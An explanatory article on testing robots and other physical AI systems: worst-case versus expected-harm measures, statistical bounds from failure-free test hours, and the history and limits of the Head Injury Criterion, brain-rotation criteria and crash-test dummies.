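# Worst-Case and Typical-Use Testing of Robots and Other Physical AI Systems

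## What worst-case and typical-use tests measure

Physical AI systems are machines whose software determines how they move, such as robot arms, humanoid robots, drones, and self-driving cars. Engineers can test their safety in two broad ways. In worst-case elicitation, testers search for the conditions or inputs that make the machine do the most harm. In typical-use testing, they measure how it behaves under conditions sampled from its ordinary use. Car safety engineers faced a similar choice decades before robot makers did, when they had to decide which crashes to stage and which injuries to count.

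People can judge a robot by the most harm it could do or by the harm they can expect from it. The choice matters because the two measures can disagree so much that a regulator using one would approve a robot that a regulator using the other would reject.

### Maximum, average and tail

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general design standard for machines from the International Organization for Standardization, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health. It defines risk as a combination of how probable the harm is and how severe. The word "combination" leaves a good deal open. Let *s* stand for a situation the robot may meet in an hour of operation, including the room, the task, the instruction and where people happen to be standing. Let *H(s)* be the harm that follows and *P(s)* the probability of that situation in ordinary use. Then:

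$$\text{worst-case harm} = \max_{s} H(s)$$

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{s} P(s)\,H(s)$$

The first formula contains no probabilities, so a situation that arises every morning counts the same as one that arises once a century. The second weights each harm by its probability, so a disaster that is rare enough counts for less than a modest number of bruises.

Average and worst-case performance both have obvious defects as a basis for decisions. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) doubted that a passenger would be happy to know that a self-driving car avoids crashing on average. They also pointed out that a car designed to rule out any crash would have to stay in the garage.

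A worst-case result also means little until the tester has said which situations the maximum covers. Without a limit, almost any strong robot arm has the same worst case, because somebody could put their head in its path and order it to swing. The tester could set the limit using two ISO terms. Intended use is use according to the maker's instructions. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the designer did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour, which would presumably include a child climbing on a household robot.

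Between the maximum and the average lie measures of the tail, meaning the worst part of the distribution of harm. The simplest is a high percentile, which financial analysts call value at risk. For a chosen share α of hours, it is the lowest level of harm that the robot exceeds in no more than that share:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha = \min\{h : P(H > h) \le \alpha\}$$

The other common one is conditional value at risk, the average harm over the worst share α of hours:

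$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u \, du$$

With α at 100% this is just the expected harm, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the maximum.

The percentile can favour a dangerous controller because it depends on where the tail of bad outcomes begins, not on how bad the outcomes in the tail are. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with two controllers. One produces costs of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The other produces costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion with the same probabilities. At α = 30%, the percentile is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimised it would pick the second, which has a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. The average of the worst 30% of outcomes is about 2.7 for the first controller and 6.7 billion for the second, so a robot that minimised this average would pick the first.

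Majumdar and Pavone also describe a result from finance that makes the two extremes look less like opposites. Tail averages, the expected value and the maximum all belong to a family of measures that one can write as

$$\rho(H) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[H]$$

where the set 𝒫 contains every pattern of use the tester is prepared to consider. If the tester is certain how people will use the robot, the set has one member and the formula gives the expected harm. If the tester will rule nothing out, it gives the worst case. For a robot that has never been in anyone's home, nobody knows *P(s)* very well, and the sensible set is probably somewhere in the middle.

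### Exposure, unsafe action and severity

Traffic researchers split expected harm into factors. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, wrote the expected number of injured people as a product:

$$E(\text{injured}) = \text{exposure} \times \frac{\text{accidents}}{\text{exposure}} \times \frac{\text{injured}}{\text{accidents}}$$

Exposure is the amount of traffic, usually in vehicle or person kilometres. The second factor is the accident risk and the third the consequence. Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety*, European guidance on assessing automated vehicles, uses the same three. For a robot the translation is fairly direct:

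$$\text{expected harm} = \text{exposure} \times P(\text{unsafe action}) \times \text{severity given contact}$$

Exposure is the number of hours people spend where the robot could hurt them, the middle term is the probability per hour that the robot does something that leads to contact, and severity is the average harm per contact.

One design change can affect more than one factor. Nilsson notes that speed affects both the accident risk and the consequence, and the same should hold for a robot arm. At half the speed, people have more time to get out of the way, and the arm hits them less hard if they don't. Exposure changes too, because a factory that believes its robot is safe will take down the fence, and people will then spend more hours beside the robot.

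A crash test measures only the third factor. It is a conditional test, which assumes the accident and measures what follows. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, runs cars into a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour with belted dummies in the front seats. Engineers convert the dummies' readings into a probability of injury with formulas such as the Head Injury Criterion, which reduces the head's acceleration over time to one number. Five stars for an occupant mean a chance of serious injury below 10%, and one star means a chance above 40%. The rating is thus the probability of serious injury given this crash, or *P*(serious injury | this crash). Hitting the barrier is equivalent to hitting a similar car head-on, so NHTSA tells buyers to compare frontal ratings only between cars within 250 pounds of each other.

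Testers treat how often a car crashes as a separate matter. NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) each have their own assessments of crash avoidance technology. IIHS's *Vehicle ratings* distinguishes crashworthiness, which is how well a vehicle protects its occupants in a crash, from technology that prevents the crash or makes it milder.

When a human drives a car, the driver mostly determines how often it crashes, and the manufacturer mostly determines how badly a crash injures the people inside. It is therefore fair to grade the manufacturer on how well the car protects its occupants in a crash.

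That division no longer works when the machine selects its own actions. A conventional factory robot repeats movements that an engineer programmed, so a safety assessor can work out beforehand where the arm will go. The usual rating scheme reflects this. Occupational Health & Safety's *A Simplified Method for Determining Residual Risk in RIA TR R15.306-2016* (2018) explains that assessors of industrial robots rate the severity of the injury, the person's exposure to the hazard, and avoidance, meaning the person's ability to sense the danger and get out of the way. The scheme has no rating for whether the robot will do something nobody programmed.

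A learned policy is a controller that engineers train from data and that maps what a robot senses to what it does. The kind now attracting most attention is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, l)$$

At each step *t*, the policy π, with learned parameters θ, takes the current observation *o* and the instruction *l* and returns an action *a*. The instruction stays fixed through the task while the observation changes. The action is a list of numbers, such as joint velocities or a command to the gripper. A current example is the Google DeepMind model announced in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026).

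*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, reserves the term "vision-language-action model" for systems that generate control commands directly, and excludes those that choose from a set of pre-trained skills. The distinction matters for testing because a tester can at least try every skill in a set of forty, whereas a model that outputs joint velocities has no fixed list of skills to try.

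The maker of a robot with a learned policy is therefore responsible for the second factor as well as the third. A robot with soft padding and weak motors might score very well in a contact test, but its policy could still repeatedly walk it into people. Contact tests also miss harm that occurs without the robot touching anyone. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research group to red-team robots, argue that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact. Their example of harm the standards miss is a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. To cover this case, the third factor would have to be widened from severity given contact to severity given the unsafe action.

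### Two robots in opposite orders

Adding up harm requires a scale. Crash researchers usually use the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which ranks individual injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). They write AIS3+ for injuries that are serious or worse. *About AIS*, from AAAM, the medical association that owns the scale, calls it ordinal, meaning that the numbers only give an order. An AIS 4 injury is worse than an AIS 2 injury but not necessarily twice as bad, so calculating expected harm requires multiplying probabilities by separate severity weights rather than by the AIS levels themselves.

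Suppose robot A bruises someone once in every 1,000 hours, which counts as 1 unit of harm, and can never cause more than 2 units. Robot B fractures a skull once in every million hours, which counts as 500 units, and otherwise hurts nobody. Expected harm per hour is 1/1,000 × 1 = 0.001 for A and 1/1,000,000 × 500 = 0.0005 for B. B's expected harm is therefore half of A's, but the maximum harm it can cause is 250 times as great.

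The tail measures fall on one side or the other depending on how far out one looks. (The figures below treat A's 2-unit injuries as too rare to affect anything but the maximum.)

| Measure of harm in an hour | Robot A | Robot B | Worse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.001 | 0.0005 | A |
| 99th percentile | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Average of the worst 1% of hours | 0.1 | 0.05 | A |
| Average of the worst 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 | 5 | B |
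| Maximum | 2 | 500 | B |

The 99th percentile can't distinguish the two robots, because both get through more than 99% of their hours without hurting anyone. The average of the worst 1% of hours ranks them in the same order as the expected value. They tie at an average of 1 unit when the tail is the worst one hour in 2,000, and the order reverses for smaller tails. For these robots, using "the worst few per cent" as a compromise between the two tests would therefore give the same ranking as typical-use testing.

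The expected-harm ranking reverses only if a skull fracture is worth more than 1,000 bruises, twice the 500 used above. FMCSA's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), which the US regulator of trucks and buses uses to price crashes, gives much lower weights. It values a person's injuries, by their highest AIS level, as fractions of a statistical life: 0.003 for minor, 0.047 for moderate, 0.105 for serious, 0.266 for severe, 0.593 for critical and 1 for maximal. On that scale a death equals about 333 minor injuries, so counting a skull fracture as 500 bruises already gives it more weight than a death. If the fracture counts as serious, it equals 35 minor injuries, and B comes out nearly 30 times better than A.

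Many people would say that no number of bruises adds up to a broken skull. They reject the sum of injuries as a measure of harm, not the arithmetic. The maximum, which is the severity of the worst single injury, is closer to what they mean.

### What a clean record supports

The failure rates used so far were invented, but a tester has to estimate them from data. Suppose each robot runs for 10,000 hours of ordinary use. Robot A will produce about ten bruises, enough for a rough estimate of its rate. Robot B has a probability of (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or 99%, of producing no injury at all.

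That spotless record is weaker evidence than it looks. A hypothetical Robot C fractures a skull once in every 20,000 hours on average, fifty times as often as B. Its expected harm is 0.025 an hour, 25 times that of A, but it would still finish the same 10,000 hours without an injury about 61% of the time.

Statisticians have a quick way to say how much a clean record rules out. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials with no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

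$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which drug regulators use for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the absence of a side effect in the data does not mean the drug doesn't cause it. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the exact version, 1 − δ^(1/*N*) for *N* clean runs at confidence 1 − δ, to learned policies. About 45 clean runs are enough to certify a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. If some runs fail, more are needed, and the number rises steeply as the observed failure rate nears the limit. A 5% limit may be acceptable if a failure means a dropped parcel, but it is far too high if a failure means a fractured skull.

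For Robot B, 10,000 hours without a fracture give an upper bound of 3/10,000, or one fracture in about 3,300 hours. The true rate is 300 times lower. The bound is valid, because the record cannot rule out any rate below it, but putting it into the expected-harm formula gives 0.0003 × 500 = 0.15 an hour, 150 times the figure for A. The tester therefore cannot claim on this evidence that B is safer, although its true expected harm is lower than A's. Getting B's upper bound on expected harm below A's 0.001 would take 1.5 million hours without a fracture, or about 170 years for a single machine. B would probably fail that test, since it has only a 22% chance of running that long without a fracture, and one fracture would raise the requirement to roughly 2.4 million hours.

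The rule also assumes that the test hours are representative of the use that matters. Ten thousand hours in a tidy laboratory therefore bound the failure rate only in tidy laboratories. Retraining the policy changes θ, so strictly speaking the count of test hours restarts from zero.

Searching for failures is much quicker, and automated search now makes it cheap to try many situations. The result has the opposite weakness, though. The worst harm a search has found is a lower bound on the maximum, because a better search might find something worse, and by itself it carries no information about how often the harm would occur. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a way to get a rate out of a search. Testers first locate the region where failures cluster, then sample it far more heavily than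 ordinary use would, and finally weight each result by how likely that situation is in ordinary operation. If testers draw situations from a distribution *Q* instead of *P*, the estimate from *n* tests is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(s_i)}{Q(s_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure in } s_i]$$

where the last term is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Robot B causes fractures only when someone kneels behind it, that this happens in one hour out of 10,000, and that in such an hour the robot has a 1/100 chance of striking the person's head. A thousand hours of testing with a kneeling dummy would then yield about ten strikes. Weighting each strike by 1/10,000 gives an estimate of one in a million per hour, from a test 1,500 times shorter than the clean run above.

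The estimate depends on the weight given to each situation. If people in real homes kneel behind the robot ten times as often as the tester assumed, the true rate is ten times the estimate, and more hours of testing with the dummy would not reveal the error. The estimate also leaves out any second cluster of failures that the search missed, which is why DNV keeps part of the test budget for situations drawn from ordinary use. DNV says the bound holds only if the test setup resembles the real system and the assumed pattern of ordinary operation is right. Someone can count how often people kneel behind a robot on a fixed factory line, but for a general-purpose machine about to enter its first thousand homes, *P(s)* is mostly a guess.

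## The head injury criterion and its pass mark

To judge the severity of a crash, engineers start with a record of how the dummy's head accelerated. They then have to work out what the same acceleration would have done to a living person. The dummy's head can't show this, because it is a padded shell of rigid aluminium that doesn't bend or crack like a skull. Nobody can run the experiment on living people, so the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) rests on a chain of substitutes for it.

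### The Wayne State curve

*Development of Improved Injury Criteria for the Assessment of Advanced Automotive Restraint* (Eppinger, Sun and colleagues, 1999), an NHTSA report, traces the head injury criterion to experiments at Wayne State University in Detroit in the 1950s. Gurdjian and colleagues struck the heads of cadavers there to study brain injury. Because concussion can't be detected in a cadaver, they measured what it took to fracture the skull and treated that as the brain's tolerance. They linked the two injuries because doctors had found that about 80% of patients with concussion also had a linear skull fracture.

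In 1960 Lissner and colleagues plotted the front-to-back acceleration a head could tolerate against how long the blow lasted, a plot now called the Wayne State Tolerance Curve. The curve slopes downwards because a head can tolerate a very high acceleration for a few thousandths of a second but only a much lower one for longer. The data for short blows came from cadavers, and the data for longer ones came from animals and volunteers.

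*Development of Improved Injury Criteria for the Assessment of Advanced Automotive Restraint* (Kleinberger, Sun and colleagues, 1998), an earlier NHTSA report, describes serious weaknesses in all of these substitutes. Volunteers have to stop before they get hurt, and most are military personnel. Cadavers have no blood pressure or muscle tension, and their tissue decays. Animals are alive, but researchers have to scale their anatomy and injuries to humans. Reconstructions of real crashes involve real injuries, but investigators can only estimate the forces. Running enough tests for a statistically solid answer would cost too much, so researchers pool the data they have and apply judgement.

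### From the curve to a formula

Gadd, an engineer at General Motors, turned the curve into a single number. On logarithmic axes much of it is close to a straight line, and the slope implies that equally dangerous blows share the same value of acceleration to the power 2.5 multiplied by time. His severity index adds this up over the whole blow:

$$SI = \int a(t)^{2.5}\,dt$$

Here *a* is the acceleration in multiples of gravity (g) and *t* is the time in seconds. The exponent gives acceleration much more weight than duration, so doubling the acceleration raises the index as much as making the blow 5.7 times longer.

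The Wayne State curve relates duration to average acceleration, though, and in 1971 Versace proposed a formula that uses the average too. NHTSA adopted a version of it as HIC:

$$HIC = \max_{t_1,\,t_2}\left\{(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}\right\}$$

To calculate it, a computer picks a start time and an end time, averages the head's acceleration between them, raises the average to the power 2.5 and multiplies by the length of the window. It repeats this for every possible window and keeps the highest result. (The maximum here runs over moments within one crash. It has nothing to do with finding the worst crash.)

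If a head decelerates at a constant 60 g for 15 milliseconds, its HIC is 0.015 × 60^2.5, or about 418. Increasing the deceleration by a quarter, to 75 g, raises HIC by about three quarters, to about 731. The US limit for adult dummies is 700, which a constant 15-millisecond pulse reaches at about 74 g.

### From 1,000 to 700

The limit used to be 1,000, and the formula originally put no cap on the length of the window, so a long, soft deceleration could produce a high score. Tests with volunteers suggested that these seldom hurt anyone. In 1986 NHTSA considered a cap of 15 to 17 milliseconds. When it applied the 17-millisecond cap to its existing crash tests, the share of failures fell from 46% to 35%. NHTSA didn't want to loosen the standard that much without also lowering the limit, so it proposed 36 milliseconds instead. With that window, a constant deceleration of 60 g just reaches 1,000.

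Kleinberger and colleagues still recommended 1,000 in 1998. The American carmakers' association asked for a 15-millisecond window and a limit of 700, as in Canada. It argued that no specimen in the skull fracture data behind HIC had suffered a fracture or brain damage with a HIC window longer than 13 milliseconds. It also cited volunteers restrained by airbags who had scored over 1,000 on the 36-millisecond version without a brain injury or a fracture.

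Eppinger and colleagues compared the two rules on 295 of NHTSA's consumer crash tests:

| | Passed old rule (36 ms, 1,000) | Failed old rule |
|---|---|---|
| Passed new rule (15 ms, 700) | 260 | 7 |
| Failed new rule | 10 | 18 |

The two rules are about equally strict, with 25 failures under the old one and 28 under the new, but the failures aren't all the same crashes. A head that decelerates at 60 g for 36 milliseconds scores 1,004 under the old rule, which narrowly fails, and 418 under the new one, which easily passes. A blow of 120 g lasting 5 milliseconds scores 789 under both, which passes the old rule but fails the new one. Eppinger and colleagues defended the extra strictness about short blows by citing uncertainty about how HIC relates to brain injury and how the limit should scale to smaller bodies. The new rule became US law in 2000.

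### What a score of 700 means

A score of 700 doesn't mark the point at which heads start to break. To turn a score into a probability, researchers fit an injury risk curve to experiments in which some specimens suffered an injury and others didn't. The curve that Eppinger and colleagues used comes from Hertz, who in 1993 fitted it to 54 head impacts. They included drops onto hard and padded surfaces, drops with helmets, and sled tests against windscreens. The scores ran from 175 to 3,400. One skull broke at 450 and another survived 2,351, so there is a wide range in which the score alone doesn't settle the outcome. Hertz's curve is

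$$P(\text{skull fracture}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln HIC - 6.96}{0.847}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In words, the logarithm of the score at which a skull breaks varies from person to person along a bell curve, and half of all skulls break below a score of about 1,060. At 700 the probability is 31%. The 60 g pulse above has a 14% chance of causing a fracture, and the 75 g pulse 33%. A car can therefore pass with nearly a one-in-three risk of a broken skull.

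With so few impacts, the fitting method also matters. Hertz used all 54 impacts in the skull data. An older method uses only the lowest score with an injury and the highest score without one. Here those would be 450 and 2,351, and the method would ignore the other 52 impacts.

Other curves give the risk of worse injuries. *Comparison of HIC and BrIC Head Injury Risk in IIHS Frontal Crash*, by Mueller, MacAlister and colleagues, uses two curves that give, for a score of 700, a risk of about 26% for a serious head injury or worse (AIS3+) and 4% for a severe one or worse (AIS4+). *Brain Injury Risk Assessment of Frontal Crash Test Results*, by Mertz and Irwin (1994), puts the risk of a life-threatening brain injury at 16% for a score of 1,000 over a 15-millisecond window.

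The skull data give no particular reason to set the limit at 700. On Hertz's curve, a regulator who would tolerate only a 10% risk of fracture would set it at about 360, and the average car of the late 1990s would have met that limit. In 40 compliance tests of 1996–1999 models, the drivers' average score was 222, which corresponds to a risk of about 3%. In both 1986 and 1999, NHTSA considered how many cars would fail under each rule as well as the biology. This is reasonable, but it makes the pass mark a policy choice about how much risk to tolerate.

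The risk also applies only if a particular crash happens, and the limit makes sense for cars because that crash is rare. If one driver in 1,000 had such a crash each year, in a car that scored exactly 700, about one driver in 3,200 would suffer a broken skull each year, which people may well accept. A machine that struck somebody's head every week with a score of 700 would also pass, but it would be intolerable.

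### The objection about rotation

The main scientific criticism of HIC is that it uses only the head's linear acceleration. Researchers have argued since the 1940s that rotation injures the brain. The brain is soft but nearly incompressible, and the skull hardly deforms, so turning the skull quickly is one of the ways to stretch the tissue inside.

Skull fracture also looks like a weak proxy for other head injuries in modern crashes. Mueller and colleagues at IIHS studied 17 belted drivers with serious or worse head injuries from frontal crashes, and only five had a fractured skull. Rotation may not have caused the other twelve drivers' injuries, but a criterion based on fractures seems poorly suited to detecting them.

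NHTSA's proposed supplement is the Brain Injury Criterion, or BrIC, which Takhounts, Craig and colleagues (2013), in *Development of Brain Injury Criteria (BrIC)*, define as

$$BrIC = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\omega_x}{66.25}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\omega_y}{56.45}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\omega_z}{42.87}\right)^2}$$

The ω values are the head's peak rotational velocities, in radians per second, as it tips towards a shoulder (*x*), nods (*y*) and turns from side to side (*z*). Each divisor is the velocity at which rotation about that axis alone would give roughly a 50% risk of severe brain injury. The divisor is smallest for turning from side to side, so that motion reaches the same risk at the lowest velocity.

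To get these numbers, Takhounts and colleagues started with 67 experiments in which researchers subjected monkeys, baboons and miniature pigs to violent head motion. They scaled the motions to human size and ran them through computer models of the human head to see how far the brain tissue stretched. This gave them a curve relating stretch to the risk of severe injury. They then used 413 pendulum and crash tests with dummies to link stretch to rotational velocity.

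The step from animals to people is the weakest. Takhounts and colleagues quote Ommaya's 1985 judgement that rotational tolerances were "reliable for the Rhesus, sketchy for the chimpanzee, and completely speculative for man". They had no animal data for the serious injury (AIS3+) curve, so they derived it from the severe-injury curve using a ratio taken from HIC. A simpler version of BrIC gives a 50% chance of concussion at 27.4 radians per second, close to the 28.3 that other researchers estimated using sensors in college football helmets. Takhounts and colleagues didn't propose a pass mark.

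### Comparisons with real crashes

Mueller and colleagues calculated both criteria for 138 IIHS tests, in which either 40% or 25% of the car's width hits a barrier at 64 km/h. They compared the predictions with 168 real crashes that had a similar pattern of damage and were at least as severe.

| Risk of serious head injury (AIS3+) | 40% overlap | 25% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Real crashes | 1.2% | 4.6% |
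| Average predicted from HIC | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Average predicted from BrIC | 27% | 32% |

Risk estimates from HIC are much closer to the real injury rates than those from BrIC, but they rank the two kinds of crash in the wrong order. BrIC's estimates rank them correctly but overstate the risk by a factor of about 22 for one kind and 7 for the other. The overstatement is probably even larger, because most of the real crashes that caused serious head injuries were more severe than the tests.

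BrIC also gave high readings when the dummy's head had touched only the airbag, whereas at least ten of the 17 injured drivers had probably hit something harder. But the real rates are uncertain, because Mueller and colleagues weighted each crash to represent the whole country, and one driver accounts for more than a third of the weighted injuries in the 25% column. Without that driver, the rate would be about 3%.

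NHTSA's researchers replied that such comparisons mix different kinds of crashes. In *BrIC and Field Brain Injury Risk*, Takhounts, Hasija and Craig simulated frontal crashes at nine angles and found much higher BrIC values at some oblique angles than head-on. Weighting the angles equally gave an average BrIC of 0.78 and a 24% risk of serious brain injury. Nearly half of real frontal crashes at those speeds are head-on, and when the researchers weighted each angle by how often it occurs, BrIC fell to 0.605 and the risk to 3.4%, compared with 3.3% in real crashes.

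They are right that a harsh test has to be weighted by exposure before anyone compares it with ordinary crashes. The near-perfect match is less convincing, for two reasons.

The first is that they averaged BrIC and then looked up the risk, which understates the risk from the dangerous angles because the risk curve gets steeper as BrIC rises. Crashes at 20 and 30 degrees towards the far side make up about 9% of the total and have a BrIC above 0.9. By the paper's figures, a BrIC of 0.854 means a 35% risk, so these crashes alone should add more than three percentage points to the overall risk. Looking up the risk at each angle and then averaging gives roughly 6%.

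The choice of curve matters even more. Takhounts and colleagues published two sets of curves in 2013, based on different measures of stretch, and recommended one of them. Mueller and colleagues used the recommended set, but the reply used the other. On the recommended curve, a BrIC of 0.605 means a 22% risk of serious injury, nearly seven times the real rate. Weighting by angle therefore explains part of the gap, and the change of curve explains most of the rest.

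Researchers are still revising the rotational measures. Takhounts and colleagues left rotational acceleration out of BrIC because it correlated poorly with stretch in their models. *Proposed Reformulation of Brain Injury Criteria (BrIC) Using Head Rotation-Induced Brain Injury* (Demma, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used a computer model of a primate's brain and concluded that a criterion probably needs both acceleration and duration. *Brain Injury Metrics and Their Risk Functions in Frontal Automotive Collisions* (Sato, Wu and colleagues, 2025) developed new risk curves for rotation and compared them with real frontal crashes.

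### Where regulators and rating programmes stand

IIHS decided against BrIC. Mueller (2025) explains in *New crash test metric can help address more types of brain injuries* that the metric handled complicated head motions poorly and often didn't show how to improve the airbag. BrIC combines the peak velocities about the three axes even if they occur at different moments, so it can treat a head that hits the airbag, slides off and then strikes the dashboard as if these movements had happened at once.

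IIHS prefers a measure from the University of Virginia called DAMAGE, which the National Football League also uses to assess helmets. It models the brain as a set of masses on springs and dampers and follows their movement through the crash. Euro NCAP's *Data Acquisition and Injury Calculation* (2026), from the European car rating programme, gives the equations, which in matrix form are

$$M\ddot{\delta}+C\dot{\delta}+K\delta = M\ddot{u}, \qquad DAMAGE=\beta\,\max_t|\delta(t)|$$

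The input *ü* is the head's rotational acceleration, δ is how far the masses move in response, and *M*, *C* and *K* are the masses, damping and stiffness. The score is the largest movement at any moment, multiplied by a scale factor β. The order and spacing of the blows therefore affect the result.

IIHS calculated DAMAGE for about 800 dummies, and for about 60 of them it detected potentially harmful head motion that HIC had missed. In January 2025 IIHS said it would start publishing the scores in its technical reports but was not ready to count them in its ratings. Euro NCAP has used DAMAGE in its ratings since 2022. Under its 2026 rules, Euro NCAP calculates DAMAGE alongside HIC for frontal crashes but only collects data for side impacts. In the main offset test of Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact* (2026), the head and neck together account for a quarter of the driver's points.

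NHTSA's *Biomechanics* lists HIC as the current regulated US head criterion and BrIC as a product of the agency's research. So a car can meet the federal head injury limit no matter how fast the dummy's head rotates, as long as the head's straight-line acceleration keeps HIC at or below 700.

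## Which bodies crash test dummies represent

A head injury score depends on whose head the dummy copies. For most of the history of crash testing, dummies have copied the body of an average-sized man.

### An instrument shaped like a person

A crash test dummy is a measuring instrument made of metal, vinyl and rubber and fitted with sensors. Engineers tune its parts to move and bend roughly as a human body would in certain kinds of impact. This match, called biofidelity, holds only for those kinds of impact, so frontal and side crashes need different dummies.

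A dummy also has to give the same reading whenever it takes the same blow. Otherwise nobody could tell whether two results differed because of the cars or the dummies. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes how NHTSA checked both properties in the THOR-05F, a new frontal-crash dummy that represents a small woman. In 570 tests at four laboratories, the standard deviation of each measurement stayed below 10% of its average. To check biofidelity, the researchers scored the dummy's responses against those of cadavers. A lower score means a closer match, and they aimed for less than 2. The THOR-05F averages 1.21, while its predecessor, the small female Hybrid III, averages 2.66. For the chest alone, the scores are 1.50 and 4.25.

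The researchers had few bodies to compare it with, though. The upper chest data came from six small women. The lower chest data came from seven cadavers and described an average-sized man, so the researchers scaled that data down.

Biofidelity also trades off against durability. The 2018 prototype's chest scored slightly better, at 1.4, but a 35 mph rear-seat test permanently bent its ribs and broke its sensors.

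Poor repeatability can change the design of cars. Euro NCAP tests side impacts with a dummy called WorldSID. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues report in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* that a slight change in the position of its arm can double the deflection of its top rib from about 20 to 40 mm, which raises the estimated risk of a chest injury from 0% to 50%. Carmakers have responded with measures that lift the dummy's arm clear of the rib. The dummy's ribs are wider than a human's at that level, so lifting the arm may not help a real passenger.

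### How the average man became the standard

The first dummies came out of US Air Force research on ejection seats and parachutes, when few women flew. Jermakian (2022) calls the Hybrid III their direct descendant in *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy*. General Motors introduced the average-sized male version in 1976, and NHTSA accepted it for compliance tests ten years later.

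Engineers then scaled the design to other bodies. The Hybrid III family now includes dummies of a large man (95th percentile), a small woman (5th percentile, so only one woman in twenty is smaller) and children aged three, six and ten. The small female dummy has female dimensions and a female pelvis, but the rest of its design comes largely from the male dummy. NHTSA added it to its regulations in March 2000 with *Anthropomorphic Test Dummy; Occupant Crash Protection*, after airbags had killed children and small adults. Euro NCAP began using it in 2015 and adopted newer dummies of a six-year-old and a ten-year-old in 2016.

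US compliance tests use dummies representing a mid-sized man and a small woman (Federal Register, 2025). Ellway and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that carmakers design seat belts and airbags mainly for the mid-sized man because the law requires nothing else. But in 2022, IIHS still used the mid-sized male dummy as the driver for all its frontal ratings. According to Jermakian, that dummy is lighter than today's average man and weighs about as much as the average woman, whom no frontal dummy represents.

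### Limits for smaller bodies

A smaller dummy needs its own injury limits. Researchers usually have too little data to set them directly, so they scale them from another body. Kleinberger and colleagues explain that scaling treats the two bodies as scale models of each other, with simple mathematical relationships between their masses and materials. If the material is the same and one body is λ times the length of the other, the same stress in the tissue corresponds to

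$$D' = \lambda D, \qquad F' = \lambda^2 F, \qquad M' = \lambda^3 M$$

where *D* is a deflection, *F* a force and *M* a bending moment.

The published limits roughly follow this pattern. Kleinberger and colleagues proposed a critical chest deflection of 102 mm for the average man and 83 mm for the small woman, a ratio of 0.81. Euro NCAP scaled the chest deflection at which a car starts to lose points from 22 mm for the man to 18 mm for the woman, almost the same ratio. The proposed critical moment for bending the neck forwards was 410 newton metres for the man and 210 for the woman, a ratio of 0.51, or about 0.8 cubed.

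A smaller head of the same material can tolerate a higher Head Injury Criterion score. A head λ times the size of another can withstand 1/λ times the acceleration for λ times as long, so its tolerable score is λ × λ^−2.5, or λ^−1.5, times the other's. A head 7% smaller could take a score about 11% higher. But children's heads also differ in material. Kleinberger and colleagues combined geometry, material properties and engineering judgement to propose limits of 1,000 for the man, the small woman and the six-year-old, 900 for the three-year-old and 660 for the infant.

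Some limits are applied to bodies very different from those in the original experiment. In the 1980s, General Motors and Ford inflated airbags in front of young pigs chosen to match the development of a three-year-old child. NHTSA's researchers used these tests to derive a critical bending moment for the neck when it bends backwards, and scaled it to every other dummy size, including the adult man.

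A dummy's injury limits can also depend on which body the researcher scales from. Ellway and colleagues report two sets of chest limits for the ten-year-old dummy. Scaling down from the adult gives 28 to 56 mm, and scaling up from the three-year-old gives 23 to 37 mm. Children's ribs rarely break because their ribcages are so flexible, so a limit based on adult rib fractures may not reflect how children get hurt.

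Euro NCAP uses the same dummy to represent people of different ages by changing the injury limits. In its 35 and 50 km/h frontal tests, the small female dummy gets no points for its chest if the chest is compressed by 34 mm or more, which would give a 65-year-old a 50% chance of a serious injury. In the 56 km/h test, the threshold is 42 mm, and the limits match the risk for a 45-year-old.

### The dispute over women's injury risk

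Women are more likely than men to be hurt in a frontal crash, and researchers disagree about how much of this is due to physical differences between the sexes. Most studies report an odds ratio, which is the odds of injury for women divided by the odds for men. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of injury. When injuries are rare, an odds ratio of 1.5 means women's risk is about 50% higher than men's.

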